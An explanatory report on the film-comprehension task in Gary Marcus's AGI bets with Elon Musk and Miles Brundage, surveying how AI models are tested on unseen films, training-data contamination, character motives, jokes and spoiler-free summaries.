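# Gary Marcus's AGI bet task of watching an unseen film and explaining it

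## Where the task comes from and what the two bets say

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind current AI. Since 2014 he has argued that a machine should show understanding by watching a programme or film and answering questions about it. He included a short version of this test in a bet he offered the entrepreneur Elon Musk in 2022. A longer version is the first task in the bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. That bet runs to the end of 2027. In both versions, an AI must watch a film and accurately explain it, which this report calls the film task.

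### A reply to a chatbot

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human while exchanging typed messages with an interrogator. In June 2014, at the Royal Society in London, a program named Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy and convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. The organisers had set the pass mark at 30%, and the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) declared that a machine had passed the Turing test for the first time. Interviewed for NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus called the 30% mark a foolish reading of Turing, who had only been guessing how far machines would have come by 2000.

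His larger complaint was that the program had won by evading questions, which can get a program through five minutes of conversation without any knowledge of the subject. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, told the university that the character's age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything", and the program relied heavily on that excuse. In Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus reprinted an exchange between the program and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, the program answered "Something between 2 and 4" and changed the subject. When he asked about a millipede, it said two and made a joke about Chernobyl mutants.

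Marcus replied in *The New Yorker* on 9 June 2014 with what he called the comprehension challenge. He restated the goal in *Scientific American* as a program that could watch "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and answer questions about what was in it. One of his sample questions, about the chemistry teacher turned drug maker in the crime series *Breaking Bad*, was "Why did Walter White consider taking a hit out on Jessie?" A viewer can infer the answer without a line of dialogue stating it, from what the two men have done to each other and what White fears will happen next. Marcus said on NPR that the program would have to build up ideas over time about what a character does, what the motive is and where the conflict lies. Joking or changing the subject would not help the program, because the judge knows the answer.

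The proposal led to a workshop in Austin, Texas, in January 2015, where Marcus and the computer scientists Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso gathered about 50 researchers. The group settled on a competition with several events instead of a single test. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016), which introduced the papers from the workshop, described a comprehension event with open-ended questions about films, online videos, podcasts and stories.

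The most detailed design for that event came from Paritosh and Marcus (2016), in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*. Their problem was where the questions should come from, since a test-setter who picks them by hand also decides, without saying so, what comprehension consists of. Their answer was a game for three people:

1. A reader and a judge both have the "document", which may be a film. A guesser never sees it.
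2. In each round either the reader or the guesser writes a question, and both of them answer it separately.
3. The judge sees the two answers without names and tries to pick out the reader. A correct pick earns the judge a point, and whichever player the judge picks also earns one.
4. The question and answers go up on a shared whiteboard, so the guesser gradually learns what the document contains.
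5. The game stops when no new question lets the judge do better than chance.

By then the whiteboard holds roughly what a person would know from having seen the film, and many runs of the game yield a bank of questions for machines. The reader has no incentive to ask anything the guesser could answer from general knowledge, so the game excludes questions that do not depend on the film. Paritosh and Marcus also concluded that comprehension is relative to a population, so schoolchildren playing the game would produce a different test from doctors. They imagined testing a program on a just-published spy thriller, before any study notes had appeared on the web, which is an early form of the unseen-film condition in the later bet.

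Nobody has run the full test. Just over a decade after Goostman, Marcus wrote in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test* that generating the questions would take a great deal of work, and scoring the answers, perhaps by hand, would take still more. He put the cost at $25 million or $50 million. So both bets use the comprehension challenge as an idea with sample questions, without adopting the game or any other procedure for producing the questions.

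### The offer to Musk, May 2022

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk posted that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and wrote, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (The Next Web, *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). On 31 May, Marcus offered to bet against that prediction in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022). People in the field use the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) loosely, so he needed to define it for the bet. He took it to mean intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a human's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who brought the term into its current use, said he was happy with the definition.

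Nobody can settle a bet on "flexible and general", so Marcus added five predictions. He adapted them from something he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written at the request of someone working with the forecasting site Metaculus. In 2029, the letter predicted, AI would not be able to:

- watch a film and say accurately what is going on: who the characters are, what their conflicts and motivations are;
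- read a novel and reliably answer questions of the same sort, going beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by working with a non-expert;
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

The tasks run from what most people find easiest to what takes a high degree of expertise, so the film comes first. The letter identifies this task by name with the comprehension challenge of 2014, but the 2022 version has no requirement about jokes and does not require that the film be new to the AI. Read literally, it would let a machine pass with a famous film that thousands of critics have discussed, as long as the machine watched the film and gave an accurate account of it.

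Musk would win if AI beat at least three of the five predictions; otherwise Marcus would. Passing the film task was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for Musk to win. In June 2024 Marcus added a clarification that a single system must do all three, because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". That is a natural reading of the original terms, but it tightened them two years after the offer, when Marcus had no opponent to agree to the change.

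The stake was initially $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched it, others followed, and within days the pool reached $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, restated the five conditions as benchmarks for AI. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the wager on the foundation's site for public bets. VentureBeat (2022) reported that Marcus was not surprised to have heard nothing from Musk. Musk never accepted the bet, so the 2022 text remains an offer.

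### The list of April 2024

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year", sooner than his earlier forecast of 2029 (Fortune, 2024). In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the sum to $10 million. Musk did not reply to this offer either. According to Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Musk also did not reply in 2026, when he moved a similar prediction to the end of 2027 and Marcus offered another $1 million.

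A few days after the 2024 offer, Marcus published a list of 14 tasks that he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. Eleven were things ordinary people do, such as cleaning an unfamiliar house or babysitting, and three were feats of the most skilled people. One of the eleven was a rewritten version of the film task. The AI must watch a "previously unseen mainstream movie", follow its plot twists and "know when to laugh". It must also summarise the film without spoilers and without "making up anything that didn't actually happen".

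Five demands were new: the unseen film, the plot twists, the laughter, the ban on spoilers and the explicit ban on invention. The questions about characters, conflicts and motivations were gone. Less depended on the exact wording than in 2022, because Musk had claimed that AI would surpass every human, and Marcus and Hankejh would have won if AI had failed at a single piece of intellectual work. The list gave examples of what AI might fail to do. Marcus allowed that AI might manage some of them in time, and he set no number that it had to reach. Eight months later, phrases from these examples became terms of a bet.

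### The bet with Brundage, December 2024

On 30 December 2024 the two men published their agreement. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks taken from the two earlier texts, which they dated to 2023 and 2024 although the letter to Musk is from 2022. They left out everything that involves physical action, partly so that the result would not hinge on advances in hardware. That removed the cook from the 2022 list, along with the driving, cleaning and childcare from the 2024 one. In brief, AI must be able to:

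1. watch an unseen film and explain it (the film task);
2. do the same for new novels;
3. write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications;
4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, on the terms of 2022;
7. write books of Pulitzer calibre;
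8. write screenplays of Oscar calibre;
9. make scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre;
10. convert mathematical proofs into checkable symbolic form.

By their account, ordinary adults can do the first four tasks, the next two take an expert, and the last four are hard even for the most proficient humans. The film task combines nearly all of the two older wordings. It keeps every requirement from the April 2024 version and restores the 2022 questions about characters, conflicts and motivations. It also adds two questions, about how these changed during the film and what the plot twist was, and a condition that the AI watch "without reading reviews etc".

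| Demand | Offer to Musk, May 2022 | List, April 2024 | Brundage bet, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film previously unseen | No | Yes | Yes |
| No reviews beforehand | No | No | Yes |
| Characters, conflicts, motivations | Yes | No | Yes |
| How these changed | No | No | Yes |
| Follow plot twists | No | Yes | Yes |
| Know when to laugh | No | Yes | Yes |
| Summary without spoilers | No | Yes | Yes |
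| Nothing made up | Only as "accurately" | Yes | Yes |

An AI could pass the film task Marcus offered Musk but fail the version he agreed on with Brundage, for instance by explaining every motive correctly but missing the jokes. The later bet, with Brundage, is more lenient about how many systems may share the work. Marcus and Brundage rule out ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task at reasonable cost, and they leave the verdict to a panel of judges.

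Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both men agree that this would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence. The film task matters more under this threshold than it did in 2022, because AI can fail only two tasks. Three of the ten are the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks, which one reader commenting on the post thought were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. If AI fails all three, it can pass at most seven tasks, so Marcus wins even if it passes the film task. If it passes only one of the three, it must pass all seven other tasks, including the film task. If it fails the film task, it must pass at least two of the three.

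If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice; if Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. If Brundage thinks he will win with probability *p*, his expected gain in dollars is 2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* = 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. The bet is a good one for him only if *p* is above that figure.

Both men have also pledged to donate their sums whoever wins, so neither saves any money by being right. The winner chooses which charities receive the full $22,000. Brundage therefore gives up control of his own $20,000 for a chance *p* of directing $22,000. If he cares only about the sum he directs, his break-even probability is still 91%.

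The terms are attractive to Marcus if he puts Brundage's chance of winning below 91%. He would have reason to accept them even if he thought Brundage would probably win, so his acceptance reveals very little about what he expects. According to an update to the post, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers are advised "not to infer Gary's beliefs from the odds".

Outside forecasters have put Brundage's chances far below his break-even point. At one stage, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* page gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17%. At 17%, Brundage's side of the bet has an expected loss of about $16,300. The same page showed a 96% forecast that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would happen before 2030, the threshold in his offer to Musk. The forecasters thought Marcus would probably have lost the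 bet Musk ignored but would probably win the one Brundage took, which sets a higher bar and allows two years less.

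## What it means to watch a film the AI has not seen

Marcus and Brundage do not define "watch", "previously unseen", "mainstream" or "without reading reviews" in their version of the film task. The meaning is clear enough for a person, who watches and listens for two hours without knowing how the story ends. An AI model may get only one still image every 26 seconds and no sound, and its training data may have included the plot.

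### How a model takes in a film

A film is a run of still images, usually 24 a second, with a soundtrack. A multimodal model (one that takes in images, sound or video as well as text) converts its input into small units called tokens, and it can hold only so many at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a description of one such model, puts the limit at up to a million. Developers therefore cut a film down before the model gets it, in some combination of these steps:

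1. Software picks still images from the film, usually at even intervals, and drops the rest. This is frame sampling.
2. The soundtrack goes in as audio, if the model accepts audio.
3. The dialogue goes in as text, either from subtitles or from a speech-recognition program.
4. A second model writes captions describing each stretch of the film, and the model that answers the questions reads those captions in order.

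The 94 recent films that Shaar, Thymes and colleagues (2026), in *LF-VideoQA*, collected run for 112 minutes on average, or 6,720 seconds. If a sampler takes one still every *g* seconds, it catches a shot lasting *d* seconds with probability *d*/*g*, up to a maximum of 1. For a three-second shot, say of a hand slipping a key into a pocket, the common settings give very different chances:

| Sampling | Stills from 112 minutes | Gap between stills | Chance of catching a three-second shot |
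|---|---|---|---|
| 64 frames | 64 | 105 seconds | 3% |
| 256 frames | 256 | 26 seconds | 11% |
| 0.2 frames a second | 1,344 | 5 seconds | 60% |
| 1 frame a second | 6,720 | 1 second | 100% |

The dialogue of such a film comes to only about 14,000 tokens. According to Google's *Advancing the frontier of video understanding with Gemini 2.5*, about six hours of video fill two million tokens at low image resolution. At that rate, the pictures and sound of a 112-minute film take about 620,000 tokens, more than 40 times as many as its dialogue, which is why experimenters so often cut down on images. The bet does not require them to do so, and Marcus and Brundage suggest a budget of around $1 million of computing per task.

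The leading models also differ in whether they accept video. *Kolab* (2026), a test of how people and AI agents work together, used Gemini models that take video directly, and gave evenly spaced frames to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which do not. Anyone who enters either of those two in the film task has to convert the film into input the model accepts.

Some Gemini models now choose which parts of a video to load, and whether to load them as frames, audio or transcript. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes this mode, which replaces the default of one frame a second. According to *Gemini Agentic Video Understanding* (2026), Agentpedia's guide to Google's documentation, the model first uses the transcript for general orientation, then requests frames where it needs them. On one set of hour-long videos, this cut the average intake per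 question from about 300,000 tokens to 36,000. This approach is sensible for looking something up in a recording, but it means a model can receive a whole film and answer after loading very little of the picture. To tell whether the model watched the film, judges would need the log of what it loaded.

### What a model knows before the film starts

Reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions of most films are on the web, and so in models' training data. This contamination lets a model answer questions about a film it has never been shown. Researchers measure it with a closed-book score, which is the model's accuracy when it is given the question, and sometimes the title, but no part of the film.

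In *Movie Facts and Fibs (MF2)*, Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the problem by choosing 53 obscure films released between 1920 and 1970, favouring those with few user reviews on IMDb. Twenty-six of the researchers watched the films and wrote 868 pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in as few words as possible. In one pair, a man brings a witness's sister to a hotel either to make the witness testify or to make her feel safe. Models judge each statement separately, so guessing gets 50% of statements and 25% of pairs right.

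Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, got 66.3% of statements right from the title and release year alone. Given 120 frames from the film, without subtitles, it got 64.2%. On pairs the difference was wider, 43.7% against 37.2%. So the model's training had covered these films despite their obscurity, and it answered more accurately from memory than when it was given frames.

The frames are part of the explanation. In a later version of the paper, Gemini with frames alone correctly rejected 81.5% of the false statements but accepted only 47.4% of the true ones, perhaps because it tended to call a claim false when the stills held no evidence for it. Evenly spaced frames had been missing evidence, since Gemini's score on pairs about a single scene rose from 38.6% to 49.4% when Zaranis and colleagues took the frames from the right part of the film instead.

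Given a Wikipedia synopsis, Gemini got 25.5% of pairs right, about what guessing gives. Subtitles helped much more, raising its score to 56.7%, or 60.6% with frames added. People who had watched the film once, without taking notes, got 84.1%. A ban on reviews therefore matters most for broad questions. A review may well name the characters and give away the twist, which the bet's sample questions cover, but it seldom explains details such as why someone went to a hotel.

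The large open-weight models in the later version got between 13% and 30% of pairs right from the title alone. Contamination varies so much between models that one model's closed-book score can't be used to predict another's.

### Sixty-one Hollywood films

In August 2026, Bamman, Chang and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, and Bowdoin College published *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, which presents a test that deals with contamination differently. They wanted popular films that anyone could legally share. They ranked each year's releases using weekly box-office reports in the trade magazine *Variety*, kept films from the top 100, and searched US copyright records for those whose owners had let the rights lapse. That left 61 sound films, none later than 1963.

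Seven of the researchers watched the films in full and wrote 779 questions with four options each. The questions cover plot, character, setting, the order of events, point of view, symbolism, the portrayal of social groups, and objects on screen. One is why a murderer did not leave the scene at once. Another is who first notices a doctor entering a room, and one of the options is that the audience does, before any of the characters.

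They then put every question to three leading models with only the film's title and year. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 39.4% correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 40.7% and GPT-5.5 38.8%, where guessing would give 25%. The models did best on matters that critics like to discuss, such as symbolism, and worst on specific visual details. Bamman and colleagues dropped 151 questions so that the three models' scores on the remaining 628 fell to about chance, and tested smaller models on those, with these percentages correct:

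| What the model got | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only (closed-book) | 26.6 | 25.2 | 22.1 |
| Transcript of the dialogue | 48.1 | 39.2 | 36.9 |
| 256 frames, no sound | 39.3 | 34.2 | – |
| Captions of stills, no sound | 46.0 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Captions of one-minute clips, with sound | 58.9 | 48.1 | 45.9 |
| Full video with sound | 61.1 | – | – |

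Each figure has a margin of error of up to 3.9 points. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. On that assumption, Gemini correctly answered about 19% of the questions without guessing when given the frames, 31% when given the dialogue and 48% when given the full video.

The film's words, supplied as a transcript, add 21.5 points to the closed-book score. The full video adds another 13 points, which come from the faces, staging, music and tone of voice that a transcript leaves out. Models score 21.8 points higher with the full video than with 256 frames. Bamman and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to the soundtrack, although the full video also contains many more images. Their reading has some support, since going from 64 frames to 256 never gained a model more than 3.6 points. Four models built for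 long video, working from 64 silent frames, did no better than the closed-book models.

Human experts scored 82.0%, 20.9 points above the best model. These experts were team members who watched ten of the films and answered 133 questions written by colleagues. They could go back to the film as often as they liked. Some of their errors came from questions with more than one defensible answer, so a perfect score was probably out of reach. The comparison with the models is also inexact. The experts had about 13 questions per film, against about 10 in the filtered set, so they probably answered some questions that the models were not given.

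Removing questions leaves a model's knowledge of a film intact. Gemini 3 Flash named the film correctly in 28.4% of attempts when shown five frames at a time without a title, so hiding the title would not make a film unseen. Still, memory does not seem to account for the 61.1%, since films with more search results on the web were, if anything, slightly harder for the models.

The test differs from the film task because its films are more than 60 years old and a model can pick the right option without being able to explain anything. The strongest models answered only from memory, while the models given the films were smaller and cheaper. It is unknown how a leading model of late 2026 would score with the full video, and 61.1% is best read as a lower bound.

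### Newer models on long video

Later results support this but are not conclusive. *TAKE 85* (2026) asked models about directors' intentions across 85 hours of film, giving them captions, subtitles, sampled frames and an analysis of the audio. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, with 62.0 on broad questions and 58.1 on specific ones. The runner-up, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 46.4 and 45.9.

Scores are much higher on long videos in general. Agentpedia reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 88.6% on LVBench, whose videos average 68 minutes, and 88.5% on another test, 1H-VideoQA. On the latter, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 79% and Claude Opus 5.0 about 65%, according to Google's chart, with image settings that Google chose. Zaranis and colleagues quote an LVBench question that asks why one numbered player pushed another during a match. A model can answer that by finding the right few seconds. These scores show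 that models can now search a feature-length recording well, but much of the film task concerns things that build up over two hours.

The leading companies have released newer models since all of these film tests. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), for example, announced Google's strongest model on 28 October 2026. As of December 2026, the measured score of roughly 60% on film narrative therefore comes from models a step or more behind the best.

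### Whether reading counts as watching

An AI that gets only a transcript of the dialogue has not watched the film in the ordinary sense, even if it passes every question the judges ask. The results above suggest that it would also miss a good deal. It would miss everything in a film such as *Flow*, a 2024 animated film about a cat in a flood, which has no dialogue.

Audio description is a spoken account of what is on screen, written by a person who saw the film and decided which glance or object mattered. If an AI relies on it, that person has done part of the task, even though nobody says that blind people who follow films this way have failed to watch them. The same goes for a screenplay, which names the speakers and describes the action, and for subtitles that identify voices and sounds.

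When a second model writes the captions, the system as a whole still starts from the picture and sound and produces everything after that itself. The bet doesn't rule out a system with several parts. In the Berkeley test, captions with sound worked about as well as the video itself. That may depend on the questions, because Shaar and colleagues found that open-weight models did better from video than from captions and subtitles when explaining what characters believed.

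A captioning model can also add its prior knowledge of a film to the captions. Claude Haiku, using captions written by Gemini, did better on the films that Gemini had more prior knowledge of. Any condition about what the AI has seen before must therefore cover every model in the system.

### Hard cases for "unseen"

If a film opens after a model's training has ended, the training data contains none of the discussion that follows its release. The film is then unseen as long as the model has no web access, since a search tool would let it find the forbidden reviews. But trailers, interviews and festival reviews can appear months before a film opens, and any novel it is based on may be decades old, so training must have ended before the plot first became public. A company may also update a model after the film's release, so the judges have to know which version they are testing.

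Most people who watch the third film in a series know the characters from the first two, so an AI may fairly know them too, as long as the questions are about what happens in the new film. A remake is harder than a sequel because the AI can already know the plot without having seen the new version. Judges can test for this contamination by asking about places where the remake departs from the original, such as a changed ending, because a model working from memory will describe the original.

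The requirements that a film be "mainstream" and "unseen" conflict, since a film becomes popular by being widely discussed. The Berkeley rule, which requires a place in the year's top 100, is clear but can identify a film only after the reviews are out. A wide cinema release would be a better criterion because distributors plan it in advance. *Flow* is a borderline case of a mainstream film, since it was an independent production but won an Academy Award. Too much has also been written about it for it to count as unseen by a current model.

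Shaar and colleagues chose films from 2023 or later to limit contamination, but a recent date protects a test only until someone trains a newer model. A design that satisfies "unseen" has to fix the order of events:

1. The judges record the exact version of every model in the system before the film's plot is public.
2. They choose the film by a rule set in advance, such as the next studio comedy or thriller to open widely that is not a remake.
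3. The AI gets the complete picture and sound, with no web access and no text that a person has written about the film.
4. The same AI first answers the same questions from the title and trailer alone, and the judges discard any that it gets right.
5. It also answers from the transcript alone, so that the judges can see how many answers need the picture.

The fourth step automates the guesser's role in Paritosh and Marcus's game. It will discard a few good questions that the AI answered correctly by luck, but this matters little if the judges write plenty.

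Academic researchers can hardly publish a test that uses a new film, because the film is under copyright, so Bamman and colleagues turned to old ones. A panel settling a bet does not have to publish the film, but it does need a lawful copy, and it should run the test soon after release because each later model is more likely to have the plot in its training data.

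## What it means to explain the plot, the motives and the jokes

In the version Marcus agreed on with Brundage, an AI watching an unseen film must follow the plot twists, explain the characters' conflicts and motives and how these changed, know when to laugh, summarise the film without spoilers and make nothing up. An AI could avoid making things up by saying very little, but it would then fail to explain the film.

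### Twists and false beliefs

A plot twist reveals that one of the viewer's assumptions was false. About 12 minutes into *Oppenheimer* (2023), the official Lewis Strauss watches Albert Einstein walk past him after a private word with Oppenheimer. Strauss concludes that Einstein disapproves of him, and later that Oppenheimer turned Einstein against him. The film shows what the two men said only at the very end, and it had nothing to do with Strauss. To follow this twist, an AI has to revise its account of the earlier scene, because Strauss built his grudge on a mistake. It has missed the twist if it lists the final conversation as one more event and still describes the earlier scene as a snub.

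Explaining characters' motives takes theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and know, including when their beliefs are false. Psychologists test it in children with a story about a girl, Sally, who puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Someone moves the marble while she is away. Children who expect Sally to look in the new place have confused her knowledge with their own. Someone watching a film has to track what a dozen or more characters believe, want and know, all of which keeps changing.

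In *Deadpool & Wolverine* (2024), Logan (Wolverine) comes from a ruined world. At minute 35, Wade (Deadpool) promises him that the agency policing the film's timelines can repair it, and Logan believes him. At minute 61, Wade admits he is not sure the agency can fix anything, which shakes Logan's trust. At minute 112, Logan sees the agency decline to rewrite his past, which settles the question. To explain how Logan's trust in Wade changes, an AI needs all three moments, because no single scene contains both the false belief and its correction. It would fail if it said that Logan knew the truth all along, or only that the two men end up as friends.

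### Ninety-four films, claim by claim

The question about Logan's trust is one of 6,327 in the test that Shaar and colleagues, at Cornell University, built from their 94 recent films. They wanted answers several sentences long, because a multiple-choice format lets a model find the right option by elimination. On average, a question draws on four scenes spread over 23 minutes. Language models did nearly all the work of building and scoring the test:

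1. One model split each screenplay into scenes. For every character, it recorded what they saw, what others told them, what they inferred and which of their beliefs were false.
2. A second model used these records to write questions, each with a list of claims that a correct answer should make.
3. The second model then checked every claim against the screenplay and removed or rewrote those without full support.
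4. A third model compared each answer with the list and marked every claim as asserted, contradicted or omitted.

A complete answer must include the core claims on the list. It may leave out the others, which supply context, but must not contradict them. The score for each question follows from three formulas:

- recall = core claims asserted ÷ all core claims
- precision = claims asserted ÷ (claims asserted + claims contradicted)
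- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a list has four core claims and one context claim. If an answer asserts two core claims, omits the other two and contradicts the context claim, its recall is 1/2 and its precision is 2/3, so its F1 is 0.57.

The best result came from Qwen3.8, an open-weight model that had the screenplay in front of it. Its F1 was 0.544, with a recall of 0.509 and a precision of 0.703. So even with the text behind the questions, it left out about half of what a complete answer needed. The older Qwen3.6 did best without the screenplay, and its scores show how much depends on the input:

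| What Qwen3.6 got | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay | 0.472 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Silent video and subtitles | 0.279 | 0.452 | 0.304 |
| Captions and subtitles | 0.222 | 0.368 | 0.244 |
| Tools for searching the film | 0.208 | 0.352 | 0.229 |
| Subtitles only | 0.149 | 0.261 | 0.165 |
| Silent video only | 0.086 | 0.172 | 0.099 |
| Captions only | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

A model given both subtitles and silent video scores higher than the sum of its scores with each alone, which makes sense for questions about belief. The dialogue contains Wade's promise, while the picture shows who was in the room to hear it. Searching the film for relevant moments worked less well than using the subtitles with frames from the whole film. A search works best when the model already knows what to look for, but a character's change of mind may depend on a scene the question does not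 mention.

The breakdown by question type is most relevant to twists. With video and subtitles, Qwen3.6 scored an F1 of 0.44 on questions about what a character wrongly believed just before acting. It scored only 0.20 on when and how a character's understanding changed, and 0.19 on the order in which a character discovered a set of facts. Providing the screenplay raised all three scores, but the same gap remained. The model was much better at describing a mistaken belief than at explaining how the character came to see the mistake, and the film task requires both.

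These scores probably understate what the best AI can do. Shaar and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and showed them one frame every five seconds without sound. They did not measure how human viewers would score. The test was built automatically and also contains errors. Two people checked 150 questions and 494 claims, and both found support in the film's screenplay for only 80% of the claims. A correct answer could therefore lose points for leaving out something false. The automatic scoring was more consistent, since two other models graded the same answers and mostly agreed with the original grader.

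The lists of claims can also be a stricter standard than a human judge would apply. Another question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* is how Wade's approach to Logan changes. Qwen3.6 answered it from four inputs, and each time it said Wade went from using Logan to respecting him. Only the answer from video and subtitles contained both core claims, one of which was that Wade ends up trusting Logan enough to follow his advice. Many people who understood the film would leave that out, and a panel might well accept all four answers.

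### Motives and conflicts

To explain a motive, an AI has to connect what a character wants to what they do. To explain a conflict, it has to say why two characters cannot both get what they want, or why one character wants incompatible things. Reporting that two people argue is not enough. In *The Brutalist* (2024), Gordon challenges his friend László over his treatment of a young employee, and László orders him off the construction site. The quarrel matters because it shows the limit of Gordon's loyalty after years of working together.

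A character's motives often become clear only later in a story. *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this with 1,000 stories told in still images and text, some of them drawn from films. In one, Debbie reaches for her phone at a formal dinner, apparently out of curiosity. Two images later the phone shows a family photograph, and loneliness becomes the better explanation. Models had to pick the motives for 4,023 such actions using two psychological schemes, one with eight broad needs and one with 16 narrower desires. An action could have more than one correct motive, and an exact match required the complete set.

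When the options described the broad needs in terms of the story, the best of eight models matched exactly 52.9% of the time, against 78.6% for people. On the narrower desires, the best model scored 30.7% and people 63.9%. Models did better when a single scene revealed the motive, as with eating or danger, and worse on status or independence, which take longer to show. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast proposed unsupported motives almost three times as often as they missed valid ones.

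Chung and colleagues also report that no model got every question about a story right more than 0.80% of the time. That standard is extremely high, because a story has about four actions on average, with four questions on each. If people's errors were independent, then given their scores on single questions, they would get all 16 right only about 0.2% of the time. The gap on single questions is better evidence that models were worse than people at reading motives. The models tested were a generation or more behind the best of late 2026.

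People matched the reference answer on the narrower desires less than two-thirds of the time, so a film will often support several accounts of why someone acted. It would be fair to fail an AI for giving a motive that the film contradicts or doesn't support, such as greed in a character who gives the money away. The AI should also be able to say which scenes support its reading.

### Knowing when to laugh

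"Know when to laugh" could mean predicting when an audience will laugh or understanding why something is funny. A program could predict laughs without understanding any of the jokes, for example by learning that laughs tend to follow a pause. A person can also explain a joke without finding it funny.

*Timing In stand-up Comedy* (Zribi, Cafiero and colleagues, 2026) used 90 filmed stand-up specials to test whether a small statistical program could predict, second by second, if a new laugh would begin in the next two seconds. Given the words and the picture, the program rated a moment just before a laugh above a moment with no laugh coming 57.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Given only the audience's laughter in the previous ten seconds, it scored 64.3%, because an audience that has just laughed is likely to laugh again. Films seldom have audible audience laughter, so that shortcut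 would not help in the film task. The program was also far simpler than a multimodal model and had only a rough summary of each minute's words, so its low score is weak evidence of what leading models can do.

People are not especially good at identifying which lines made a live audience laugh. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) asked models and people to pick out those lines from 51 short stand-up transcripts. The best model scored about 51% and people 41%. The models were from 2024 and had only the text. Many people would fail a test that required them to match an audience laugh for laugh, so judges would do better to pick moments when nearly everyone in a cinema laughed.

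Explaining a joke is closer to what Marcus has asked of machines since 2014, and it seems to be the harder part. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026), a survey of work on funny images, identifies the main difficulty as reasoning about why a picture and its text are funny together and what a viewer has to know to get the joke.

*v-HUB* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models explain 1,218 funny videos that need no speech, 267 of them from Charlie Chaplin's silent films and the rest from the internet. In one, a cow spins as it hangs from a rescue helicopter, and the text on the screen reads "milkshakes". A model that describes the rescue accurately but misses the pun has not explained the joke. The researchers compared the points in each model's explanation with those in a human one and combined recall and precision into an F1 score. GPT-4o scored 0.374 when given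 a detailed human description of the video, but 0.206 when given the silent video itself. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.342 to 0.175, and adding sound made no difference to its score.

One person rated a sample of 50 explanations for accuracy and logic on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o averaged 0.654 from the description and 0.576 from the video, a much smaller drop than in the automatic score. The automatic score penalises valid points that the human explanation lacks, so it probably exaggerates how badly the models did. The two models date from 2024 and 2025.

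The clips average 14 seconds, and each contains everything needed to get the joke. But in a film comedy, a line in the last act may be funny only because of something a character said an hour earlier. None of these studies tests such jokes, so there is no direct measurement of whether an AI knows when to laugh at a whole film.

### A summary without spoilers

To keep a twist out of a summary, the writer has to know which fact is the twist. Even a summary that leaves out the ending can reveal the twist if it describes the opening carelessly.

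In *The Sixth Sense* (1999), a former patient shoots the child psychologist Malcolm Crowe. The following autumn, Crowe tries to help a boy named Cole, who says he sees dead people. At the end Crowe realises that he died of the gunshot wound and that only Cole has been able to see him. An AI might begin its summary in any of these ways:

- "The ghost of a psychologist helps a troubled boy." This is true but reveals the twist.
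- "After recovering from a gunshot wound, a psychologist helps a troubled boy." This hides the twist but is false, since Crowe never recovered.
- "Months after a former patient shoots him, a psychologist tries to help a troubled boy." This is true and gives nothing away.

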